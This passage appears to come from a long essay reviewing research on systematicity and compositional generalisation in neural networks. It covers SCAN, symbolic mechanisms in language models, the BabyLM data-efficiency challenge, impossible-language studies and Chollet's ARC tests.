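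The example depends on each output unit having its own weights and learning separately from the rest. Adding hidden layers doesn't remove the problem, since the last unit still never has to output a 1 in training. But if each output unit multiplies its own digit by a shared weight w, training on the first three digits pushes w towards 1, and the network copies 1111 correctly. Convolutional networks share weights across an image in much the same way. A network with a single input unit for the number's value would also succeed, because a weight of 1 copies 15 as well as it copies 14.

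Marcus's answer returns to the second horn of the dilemma. A shared weight applies the same operation to whatever digit appears, so a network that uses one has something that works like a variable. In the Nautilus essay, he says that the network models that captured facts about human language were the ones with mechanisms that map onto operations over variables.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair. "Copy the number" and "copy three digits, then write 0" fit the training pairs equally well. People have copied things all their lives, whereas the network starts from random weights and has seen eight numbers.

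### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later gave similar problems to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then a standard tool for machine translation. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017, published at a conference in 2018) introduced SCAN, a small language of commands. The network reads a command such as "jump twice and run" and has to produce the actions JUMP JUMP RUN.

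Results depended on how Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes three divisions. The networks were almost perfect on a random division. They did very badly when the test commands called for longer sequences of actions than those in training, and when they had to combine a word they had learned only in isolation, such as "jump", with other words. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports an average of 100% on a random division and 12.5% on a division that required a systematic rule.

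*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) traces the failure with new verbs to how the networks encoded them. A recurrent network generalises by similarity, so it can handle a new combination with "run" if it encodes "run" much as it encodes "look". A verb it has seen only in isolation gets an encoding unlike those of the other verbs, so what the network has learned about them doesn't carry over. The study's own tests used familiar words in a new arrangement, such as "jump around right". The networks did better on some of these, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

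Others doubted that SCAN was a good test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argues that a model could succeed on SCAN without strong generalisation. Convolutional networks then improved on the recurrent ones, but their mistakes followed no pattern, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

Lake and Baroni thought the failures mattered in practice because systematic learners need less data. Someone who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can use it immediately in many kinds of sentences. A network that has to see the word in each kind of sentence needs far more examples, which they suspected was one reason networks needed so much training data.

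### A network that practises learning rules

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could solve such problems after a different kind of training. The network had to translate made-up words, which stood for colours or operations, into rows of coloured discs. If "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three blue discs. Other operations reversed the order of two groups or put one colour on both sides of another.

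The meanings changed from one training problem to the next, so memorising them did not help. Each problem was a single string containing a few solved examples and a new phrase to translate, and the network had to work out the meanings from the examples without any change to its weights. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system gets better at learning new problems by practising on many small ones. In Lake and Baroni's evaluation problems, one colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, as "jump" had in 2018, and the network had to combine it with operations it had seen applied to other colours.

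Lake and Baroni gave the same problems to people, who had no such practice. People gave the answer the rules require about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, add that the network matched the variety of people's answers better than a purely symbolic model could, because people often use shortcuts that depart from the rules.

Goodale and Mascarenhas object on three grounds. First, the result concerns behaviour, and Lake and Baroni don't explain why their training should guarantee systematicity. Second, the network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training. The operations it practised produced between two and eight discs, so it could have met "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". Third, it behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it had practised. The second and third objections do more to weaken the comparison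 with people, since someone who understands "three times" would hardly be puzzled by "nine times". The experiment does show that neural networks don't necessarily fail such tests, but not that practice alone made the difference, because the networks that failed in 2018 were recurrent and this one was a transformer. Practice probably mattered, though, since Griffiths and colleagues report that new architectures alone had not solved the problem.

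### Symbols inside language models

A language model's training is closer to this kind of practice than to SCAN. The model is trained on trillions of words on nearly every subject, and it often has to pick up a pattern early in a text to predict what comes later. Marcus has argued for adding a symbolic component to such systems. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay that discusses models from around 2022, Browning and LeCun reply that networks can learn to manipulate symbols from experience, as people may do. Researchers have since looked for symbols inside trained models.

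Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model from 2024. They gave it two examples of a pattern, such as "pen moon pen" and "fox lamp fox", followed by an unfinished third, "sock tree". The answer is "sock" because the pattern is ABA; if it were ABB, the answer would be "tree". The model was right 95% of the time, even though the words were arbitrary, so associations between them could not help. Marcus and colleagues had used the same patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

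The study traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Heads in the early layers label a word by its place in the pattern. In "pen moon pen", the third word repeats the first, so it gets the label A. Heads in the middle layers use the completed examples to predict which label comes next. Heads in the late layers then find the word that has this label in the unfinished example, so the label works as a variable whose value here is "sock".

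To check that the early heads encode the label and not just the word, Yang and colleagues compared texts such as "pen moon pen" and "moon pen pen". Both end in "pen", which is A in the first text and B in the second. Copying the heads' activity from one text to the other moved the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Switching off the most important heads in each group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect. The labels kept some trace of the particular word, so they were not perfectly abstract.

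McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's structure in seven language models. They searched for lists of numbers for words and roles that came close to the model's own encodings when combined by his method. When they replaced the real encodings with these artificial ones, the models' output hardly changed.

They also edited one part of an encoding at a time. From the encoding of "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted "clever" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, then responded as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 correctly changed the answer from −14 to −34. Over 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended response about 90% of the time. This partly answers the worry that John is not really a part of the sum 4, −2, 3, 1, because if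 replacing a part changes the model's behaviour in the right way, the model is using that part.

A model could still store "clever as subject's adjective" and "clever as object's adjective" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted their lists without some of the pairings, then tested whether the lists could predict the model's encodings of those pairings. If the model had stored each pairing separately, the predictions should have been no better than guesses. They were clearly better for nearly all the models and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

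The researchers had to propose the roles for each task, and the tasks were narrow. Their method would also fit several other schemes for combining words with roles, so it does not single out Smolensky's. This research also comes from a small circle. Taylor Webb co-wrote both the Llama study and the review by Griffiths and colleagues, and Thomas McCoy also co-wrote that review.

### Why the mechanisms appear

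Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured how much a network relied on an abstract label by replacing the average activity for A with the average activity for B and counting how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

The result depended heavily on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks solved new problems but switched only 5% of the time, so they must have relied mostly on something other than the label. With 500 words or more, they switched nearly every time. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the switching rate for the 100-word vocabulary from 5% to 95%. Much longer training also eventually produced the labels, even with a small vocabulary.

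One of their tests resembles Marcus's example. In training, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The test reversed these roles, much as 1111 has a 1 in a position where Marcus's training data had only 0s. Networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but succeeded with a much larger one. Marcus's network has a vocabulary of two, so its failure may be partly due to its limited data as well as its architecture.

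Li and Webb also gave each position in the text its own weights in part of every layer, and in another version removed attention altogether. Both kinds of network still switched every time. This counts against the idea that only a special architecture can learn such rules. It doesn't refute Marcus's example, because even the network without attention used one encoding for each word wherever it appeared, and one set of outputs for all words. It is uncertain whether the finding carries over to large models. The small transformers developed the early heads that label words, but applied the pattern differently from Llama3-70B, and nobody knows how the network without attention did it.

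### Where networks still fail to combine what they know

The failure closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example concerns facts learned in training. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A person who learned a country's capital but could not name the country when given the city would come close to the isolated mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible.

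McCoy and colleagues discuss a failure that seems to contradict their own findings. In 2020 Kim and Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. A network that combines words with roles systematically should have handled the new role easily. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly encodings only for the combinations it has seen in training. They have not tested this explanation, but it would reconcile the two results. It would also mean that a model can look systematic on familiar combinations and fail on slightly different ones.

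Griffiths and colleagues list other gaps. Misspellings or unusual capitalization can lead a language model to give a dangerous answer it would otherwise withhold. Image generators may attach a property to the wrong object, or fail on rare combinations. In Browning and LeCun's example, a request for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel sometimes produced a pink beagle. Most of this evidence comes from superseded models, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems now get wrong.

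*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, attributing such failures to architecture and arguing that refining current designs probably can't fix them. Its evidence includes a report that models able to solve competition mathematics failed on grade-school problems that combine several steps. The failure is striking, but it doesn't show what caused it. Li and Webb's networks with small and large vocabularies had the same architecture, yet only some passed the reversed test.

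### Implementation, but not "mere" implementation

The findings are consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, whose second horn allowed for systematic networks. They also support the premise that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity, since Li and Webb could produce or prevent it by changing the data. But they suggest an explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider. When training is varied enough, keeping track of roles may be the solution that gradient descent finds. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) quotes their complaint that connectionism treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling", and observes that such modelling has turned out to be very powerful. Varied training may not explain systematicity in people, however, because language models are trained on far more text than any child hears.

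Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind, since networks without built-in symbols show it too. The work on Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS weakens this argument. If networks behave systematically because they have acquired something like symbols, systematic behaviour may be a sign of symbols after all. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that the networks learned from text, code and mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems.

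The evidence favours the second horn, although "implements" is too strong if it means an exact match. The labels in Llama3-70B carry traces of particular words, and one in ten edits to GPT-OSS did not have the intended effect. McCoy and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's encoding of the final full stop. It was right 71% of the time with the real encodings and 96% with tidier artificial ones, a gap that would be expected if the real encodings follow Smolensky's structure only approximately. An approximate match is much closer to Smolensky's position than to Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

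It is also wrong to say that a network "merely" implements symbols, because the details of the implementation could teach us something about what symbols are and how a mind could acquire them. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare a cognitive scientist to someone working out the rules of chess by watching people play. The rules don't depend on what the pieces are made of, and one can even play with coconuts. But an observer who noticed that all the pieces in the front row looked alike would have a good clue that they move alike.

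Neither horn of the dilemma implies a limit on what larger networks can do. A network on the first horn might get every answer right and leave us without an explanation, like the list of four sentences, and a network on the second would combine ideas by the same means as a symbolic system. Marcus's version comes closer to claiming a limit, because Browning and LeCun take him to hold that a system without symbol manipulation at the start will never have it. Llama3-70B is evidence against that. Reviving the claim would require identifying combinations that networks keep getting wrong regardless of their size or the variety of their training, and the failures reported so far don't establish that such combinations exist.

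## Learning language from a child's amount of data

Some linguists and cognitive scientists argue that children bring an inductive bias to language that neural networks lack, and that this separates human cognition from deep learning. As evidence, they say that children need much less data than language models do. The linguists Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro, among others, also claim that language models learn languages impossible for people as readily as they learn English.

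### The size of the gap

Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). That is about 27,000 words a day. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) gives a much lower figure of at most a few thousand a day. At 5,000 a day, a child would hear about 9 million words by age five.

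Current models typically train on trillions of words. One trillion is 20,000 times the higher estimate of what children hear, 50 million words, and ten trillion is 200,000 times. With the lower estimate, the ratios are more than five times as large. A child hearing 27,000 words a day would need about 100,000 years to hear a trillion. Developers usually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their figures are higher than word counts would be.

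These ratios leave out most of what a child learns from. A child who hears the word "cup" may be looking at one or reaching for it, and someone responds if she asks for it. Popescu-Belis stresses this constant interaction and adds that a language model's knowledge has no basis in sensing or moving. A child's brain is also the product of evolution, whereas a network starts from random weights, so training may have to supply some of what the child has at birth. Chomsky and his critics disagree about whether children are born with anything specific to grammar.

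The ratios may also mislead in the other direction, by greatly overstating how much text a model needs to match a child's grammar. Much of a model's training text teaches it things that no young child knows, such as how to summarise a contract or translate Dutch. To find out how much it needs for grammar alone, researchers have to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

### Training on 10 or 100 million words

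Every year since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on a child's amount of data. One track allows a training corpus of 10 million words and another allows 100 million. Since the third round, in 2025, the challenge has also limited rereading. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current limits as 100 million words of total exposure in the smaller track and a billion in the larger, so a model can read a full-size corpus at most ten times.

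The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues compiled the following scores.

| Who took the test | Words in training corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
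| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | | about 90% |
| People's pooled judgements | | 96% |

GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Its BLiMP scores are close to those of individual people. But BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, and the dispute about how children learn language concerns rarer ones. Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that what children hear fits many grammars, so they must have innate constraints that lead them to the right one.

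Questions are the standard example. Changing "The dog is hungry" to "Is the dog hungry?" fits two rules: move the first "is" to the front, or move the main clause's "is" to the front. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which any English speaker would recognize as a mistake. Simple sentences fit both rules, so the learner's inductive bias determines which rule it learns, as with the thin-pen scans of eights and sevens.

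Small language models do badly when trained on a child's amount of data. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a test of constructions that feature in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

The main scores have improved little in recent rounds. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the 100-million-word winner averaged 58.4 on language tests, while the best version of GPT-BERT, retrained for comparison, averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3, but it scored only 8.4 for human-likeness, against 31.5 for another entry. The human-likeness score includes, for example, whether people read more slowly at words the model gives a low probability.

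*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the fourth round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores by 6 May 2026 on tests like BLiMP were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The English score is below GPT-BERT's 86%, but GPT-BERT competed in a round with no limit on how many times models could train on the same text, and the May scores came early in the fourth round.

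The larger gaps now seem to be outside basic grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did worse than both that model and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. In another study, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, especially by saying too much or too little.

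BabyLM models also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, as Llama3-70B did with "pen moon pen". Earlier research found that the attention heads needed for this appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If we count a token as a word, that is 50 to 100 times what a five-year-old has heard.

Attempts to make the data more childlike have had mixed results. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as when trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that models and children learn by different computations. But they also cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech directed at them. Such speech may therefore not be essential for children either.

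Adding pictures has not closed the gap. No entry in the 2024 image track beat the organisers' own models, and one 2025 study found that training on images lowered grammar scores. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees and does, so these results are weak evidence about whether children's other senses help them learn language.

Feedback looks more promising. In the winning 2025 entry to an interactive learning track, a Llama model graded stories written by a small model. Fewer than a million tokens of interaction improved the small model's storytelling about as much as training on 100 million tokens. But the Llama model had learned from far more text than a child hears, so the system as a whole did not learn from a child's amount of data.

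Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), who organised the first round of BabyLM, reviewed its results in *Bigger is not always better*. They concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of data, though not yet by plausible human mechanisms. Bazin and colleagues say the results do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. These conclusions are compatible, since a model can learn most of the common constructions and still fail at the rare ones Chomsky had in mind. Failing at the rare constructions also does not show that learning them requires innate grammar, because a better general-purpose learner might manage without it.

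### Languages people supposedly cannot learn

The second claim is about which languages a learner can acquire. Linguists generally hold that grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, and that no human language has rules based on counting words. In "She cleans the old wooden table", the ending "-s" goes on the verb. An impossible rule might put it four words later:

- She clean the old wooden table S.
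- She clean the table in the S hall.

In the second sentence, the marker lands inside the phrase "the hall" because that is where the count ends.

Chomsky and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argue that a theory of the human language faculty must explain why people can learn some languages but not others. If a model learns both kinds equally well, its success with English explains nothing about that faculty.

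Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* that proponents of this claim had cited only one experiment, a 2020 study by Mitchell and Bowers. In that study, recurrent networks trained on unnatural versions of English, including reversed sentences, still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

Kallini and colleagues ran the first large test. They altered the BabyLM corpus in different ways and trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, from scratch five times on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence, or used the counting rule above. Each had a control version close to normal English.

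They measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The models learned the normal versions faster and reached lower perplexities on them. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles.

For the counting rule, the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the verb's marker in its proper place. Models trained on the normal rule gave a lower probability when the sentence broke the rule. The result contradicts the claim that GPT-2 learns everything equally easily. It doesn't show that GPT-2 can't learn the counting rule, and the researchers found that models developed orderly internal mechanisms for applying it.

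### Were these the right languages?

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that a random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that language models learned several of the other impossible languages easily. The first point is clearly right. Suppose a language has 1,000 equally likely sentences, each made of five different words, and no two sentences use the same set of words. Five words can be ordered in 120 ways, so random shuffling turns 1,000 possible strings into 120,000, which any learner, human or artificial, would predict less well.

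The objection is weaker for reversals and fixed shuffles. They turn each of the 1,000 sentences into exactly one new string, so a perfect predictor would do as well as before. If GPT-2 does worse, the cause must lie in GPT-2 and the amount of text it had. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) reports that the hardest languages tend to be those that disrupt local statistical patterns. This suggests a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Human languages have this property, but preferring it isn't the same as preferring rules based on phrases.

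Later studies tested more languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models largely learned a real language better than altered versions of the same language, but did not learn every real language better than every impossible one. The second comparison is very demanding, since real languages also differ in how predictable their texts are. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), however, found that models learned real languages about as easily as impossible versions of them, and often did better on the impossible versions.

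*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that GPT-2 small learned English better, with a final prediction error of 0.83 against 1.81 for reversed English. The study trained only one model per language, so it adds little to the five-run results from 2024.

Model size may matter more than any of these details. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that models with billions of parameters, after further training on samples of impossible languages, did about as well on them as on possible ones. Models with millions of parameters did much worse on the impossible languages. So Chomsky's claim may be wrong about GPT-2 small but closer to right about large models. However, unlike a child learning a first language, the larger models had already learned ordinary language, and they may have used that knowledge to decode the altered versions.

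The evidence about people is also less clear than the word "impossible" implies. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models, points to a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues in which adults learned an artificial version of Italian with impossible rules. They learned it about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Moro and others emphasise that the two kinds of rule engaged different brain regions, so the participants may have treated the impossible rules as a puzzle. If so, the speed and accuracy of learning, which researchers mostly measure in models, would not distinguish possible from impossible rules even in people.

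Large models could still tell us something about human language even if they learn possible and impossible languages equally well. A model that learned the correct rule for questions from 50 million words would show that those words contain enough evidence for a learner with no built-in grammar. BabyLM models have not yet done this, which weakens the argument. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest that researchers can also compare which languages different models learn easily to investigate which biases help. They acknowledge that this does not directly tell us which languages are possible for people.

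### Similar judgements, different processing

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews comparisons of finished models with adults and finds that similar results often come from different processing. One example is how natural a sentence sounds. A model's raw probability is a poor measure of this, because it is lower for long sentences and rare words. One correction is

score = (log P(sentence) − log P(words)) / length

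where P(words) is the probability based only on how common each word is. Suppose that for a four-word sentence the two logarithms are −20 and −28. The score is 8/4 = 2. With rarer words they might be −32 and −40, and the score would still be 2.

In 2017, the best network's corrected scores had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings. In a 2026 study, GPT-4o's own ratings reached a rank correlation of 0.89. But context affected models and people differently. When people read some text first, their ratings of a sentence move towards the middle of the scale. A picture has little or no effect on people's ratings, but it shifted the models' ratings towards the middle. The researchers suggest that people can disregard the picture, while models treat it as part of the sentence's context.

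Nested sentences show how a supposed limit can result from an unfair test. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". A 2022 study found that transformers were almost perfect without "near the cabinet" but worse than chance with it, whereas people generally did better. Andrew Lampinen noticed that people had received instructions and the models had not. He gave two example sentences to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. With these, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version outperformed them on almost every structure.

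Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's proposal that models do better here because they have perfect access to everything in their context, while people have limited memory. On this view, models process language differently from people partly because they lack this limitation.

People still told more coherent stories about a series of film images, scoring 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence against 0.45 for the best models. A longer prompt narrowed the gap to 0.48 against 0.46. Human stories were also much less predictable. Lappin suggests that this reflects greater originality and understanding, but models usually write by choosing likely words, so their predictability may partly reflect how people run them.

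Lappin also argues that models rely on pattern recognition and reason poorly outside the domains they trained on. Much of his evidence comes from superseded models such as BERT, Llama-2 and GPT-4o, so it can't establish a limit for current ones. Some of it also doesn't fully support his conclusion. When RoBERTa, an older model, was tested on inferences from scientific papers, it lost only about 2 points when the subject changed to another branch of computer science.

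### If text runs short

Learning slowly is different from being unable to learn. Suppose one learner gets 90% on a grammar test after 50 million words and never improves. Another needs 5 billion words to reach 90%, but gets 97% after 500 billion. The first uses data more efficiently, but the second has the higher final ability. If only a billion words exist, the second learner never catches up, even though its design allows a score of 97%.

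Large models resemble the second learner on nested agreement, because they have trained on vastly more words than people and do better. BabyLM's results therefore can't support a ceiling claim about grammar in general, but they do suggest that models will struggle where data is scarce. BabyBabelLM, a collection of training texts in more than 45 languages, has only a million words for some of them, about 2% of what a child hears by age five. A child can become fluent in such a language, but a model would probably need to carry over what it had learned from other languages.

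If useful text in general became scarce, models' inefficient learning would limit how much developers could gain by making them larger. Developers could try to extract more from each word. In BabyLM, the most effective methods changed the training objective or the architecture, while ordering texts by difficulty did not consistently help. Repeated training on the same text improved scores in 2024. Artificial text helped when researchers mixed it with natural text, but not when it dominated the corpus. François Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning efficiency, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers poor generalisation a central weakness of current models, so neither would regard a shortage of text as the only problem.

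A limit on final ability would be more serious, because more text would not remove it. The evidence for one would be a task on which scores levelled off below the human level even as models trained on more relevant text. BabyLM can't provide that evidence, because its main tracks limit models to 100 million words of text, not counting repeats.

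## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC tests

A language model that is trained on a thousand times as much language as a child encounters, and gets the same grammar score, has learned less efficiently than the child. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on this kind of comparison. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill, and that skill is the product of intelligence. He also made a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for intelligence in this sense.

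### Skill and what it costs to acquire

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its makers may have put the skill there directly. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The system's score on that task is then little evidence of how it would cope with a task they had not foreseen.

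In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over the scope of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Skill is the system's average score on the test cases. The other terms depend on the task's solution, defined as the shortest program that does well enough on those cases.

- Scope is the set of tasks on which we want to compare systems. Each task has a value, which is how much we care about it.
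- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies and the system has not yet absorbed, divided by the length of the solution. A slow learner may need the same information many times, and each time counts, so experience can exceed 1.

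Suppose a task has a value of 1, a solution 1,000 bits long and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Two learners each start with 100 bits of the solution, so their priors are 0.1, and each reaches a skill of 0.9. The first needs 400 bits of experience and the second needs 4,900.

- First learner: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9
- Second learner: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.09

A test of skill would rank the two as equal, but by Chollet's formula the first is ten times as intelligent. A third system that contained the whole solution from the start could also score 0.9, but its generalisation difficulty would be zero, so its intelligence by the formula would also be zero.

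Nobody can calculate these values exactly for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to research and does not claim that it is the only correct definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, and it is enough to make a test of efficient learning worthwhile.

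### Fitting a curve and adapting to novelty

In 2019 Chollet wrote that "intelligence is not curve-fitting". He meant that a system which finds only the simplest rule fitting its past data will fail when the future is different. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule mislabels it. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

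The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that storing the points is a better policy. If −0.1 had been false, the simplest rule would have done better.

Chollet's current version of the dividing line appears in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data and then frozen, so it works like a static database. It can retrieve and blend stored patterns, but it cannot build a new program for a situation unlike any in its training. In his sense, intelligence requires both extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them on the fly. Deep learning does the first, though with far more data than people need. He says classic deep learning models have "zero ability" to do the second.

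He also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. Someone who sees many beetles can group them by overall resemblance and form a picture of a typical member of each group. A programmer who notices that two pieces of software contain exactly the same steps can write those steps once and reuse them. Chollet thinks deep learning is good at the first kind and has almost no capacity for the second. In his example, a network that has learned to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten, whereas a few lines of ordinary code will sort a list of any length.

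The textbook makes an exception for test-time adaptation, which means learning or searching while working on the test problem. A system can adjust its weights on the examples in a new puzzle, or search through many possible reasoning steps before it answers. The line therefore now separates static systems from adaptive ones, rather than neural networks from people. A network trained by gradient descent can be on either side, depending on whether it adapts after it receives the problem.

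Even for static networks, "zero ability" is too strong. With its weights frozen, Llama3-70B could follow the pattern of "pen moon pen" and complete "sock tree" with "sock". Chollet replies that in such cases the model is fetching a small program it memorised in training. But applying a stored program to arbitrary new words already involves some recombination.

### One puzzle and three rules

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. The puzzles assume no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which Chollet takes to be close to what people are born with. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

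*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced ConceptARC, a collection of simpler ARC-style puzzles that each test one idea, such as "inside and outside". The puzzle below follows the pattern of one of them. Each of its grids has a black background and a few separate shapes.

| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom, with number of cells | Shapes left in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue 2, green 9, yellow 4, red 2 | green, yellow |
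| Example 2 | grey 1, orange 4, blue 3 | orange |
| Test | green 9, red 1, blue 3 | ? |

The rule can't be about particular colours, because blue and red disappear in the first example and grey and blue in the second. A rule of removing the smallest shapes would fit the first example, where blue and red tie for smallest, but in the second it would remove only the grey cell and leave the blue shape.

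Removing the two smallest shapes works in both examples, and so does removing the top and bottom shapes. On the test, the first rule leaves the green square and the second leaves the single red cell, which is the intended answer. The solver has to rely on its inductive bias to choose between the rules, as with the ink rule and the loop rule for handwritten digits.

### From 0% to over 90% on grids

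Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run competitions on the puzzles. The foundation has since released two further tests and calls the original ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

| Test | Released | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 88% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% in May 2025 | over 90% in July 2026 |
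| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% at release | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

ARC-AGI-1 was Chollet's best evidence that larger models would not be enough. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, language models grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but the scores of those that answered without extended reasoning rose only from 0% to around 10%. He tells readers that they would easily score above 95%. That estimate is high, since *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a human average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

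In the 2024 competition, the grand prize required a score above 85%. The best program, which combined a language model with test-time training, reached about 54%. That December, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet wrote that it was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

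The ARC puzzles are a good example of a limit on one way of using networks. Making models larger helped little while they still had to answer immediately, but performance improved greatly once models could reason before answering.

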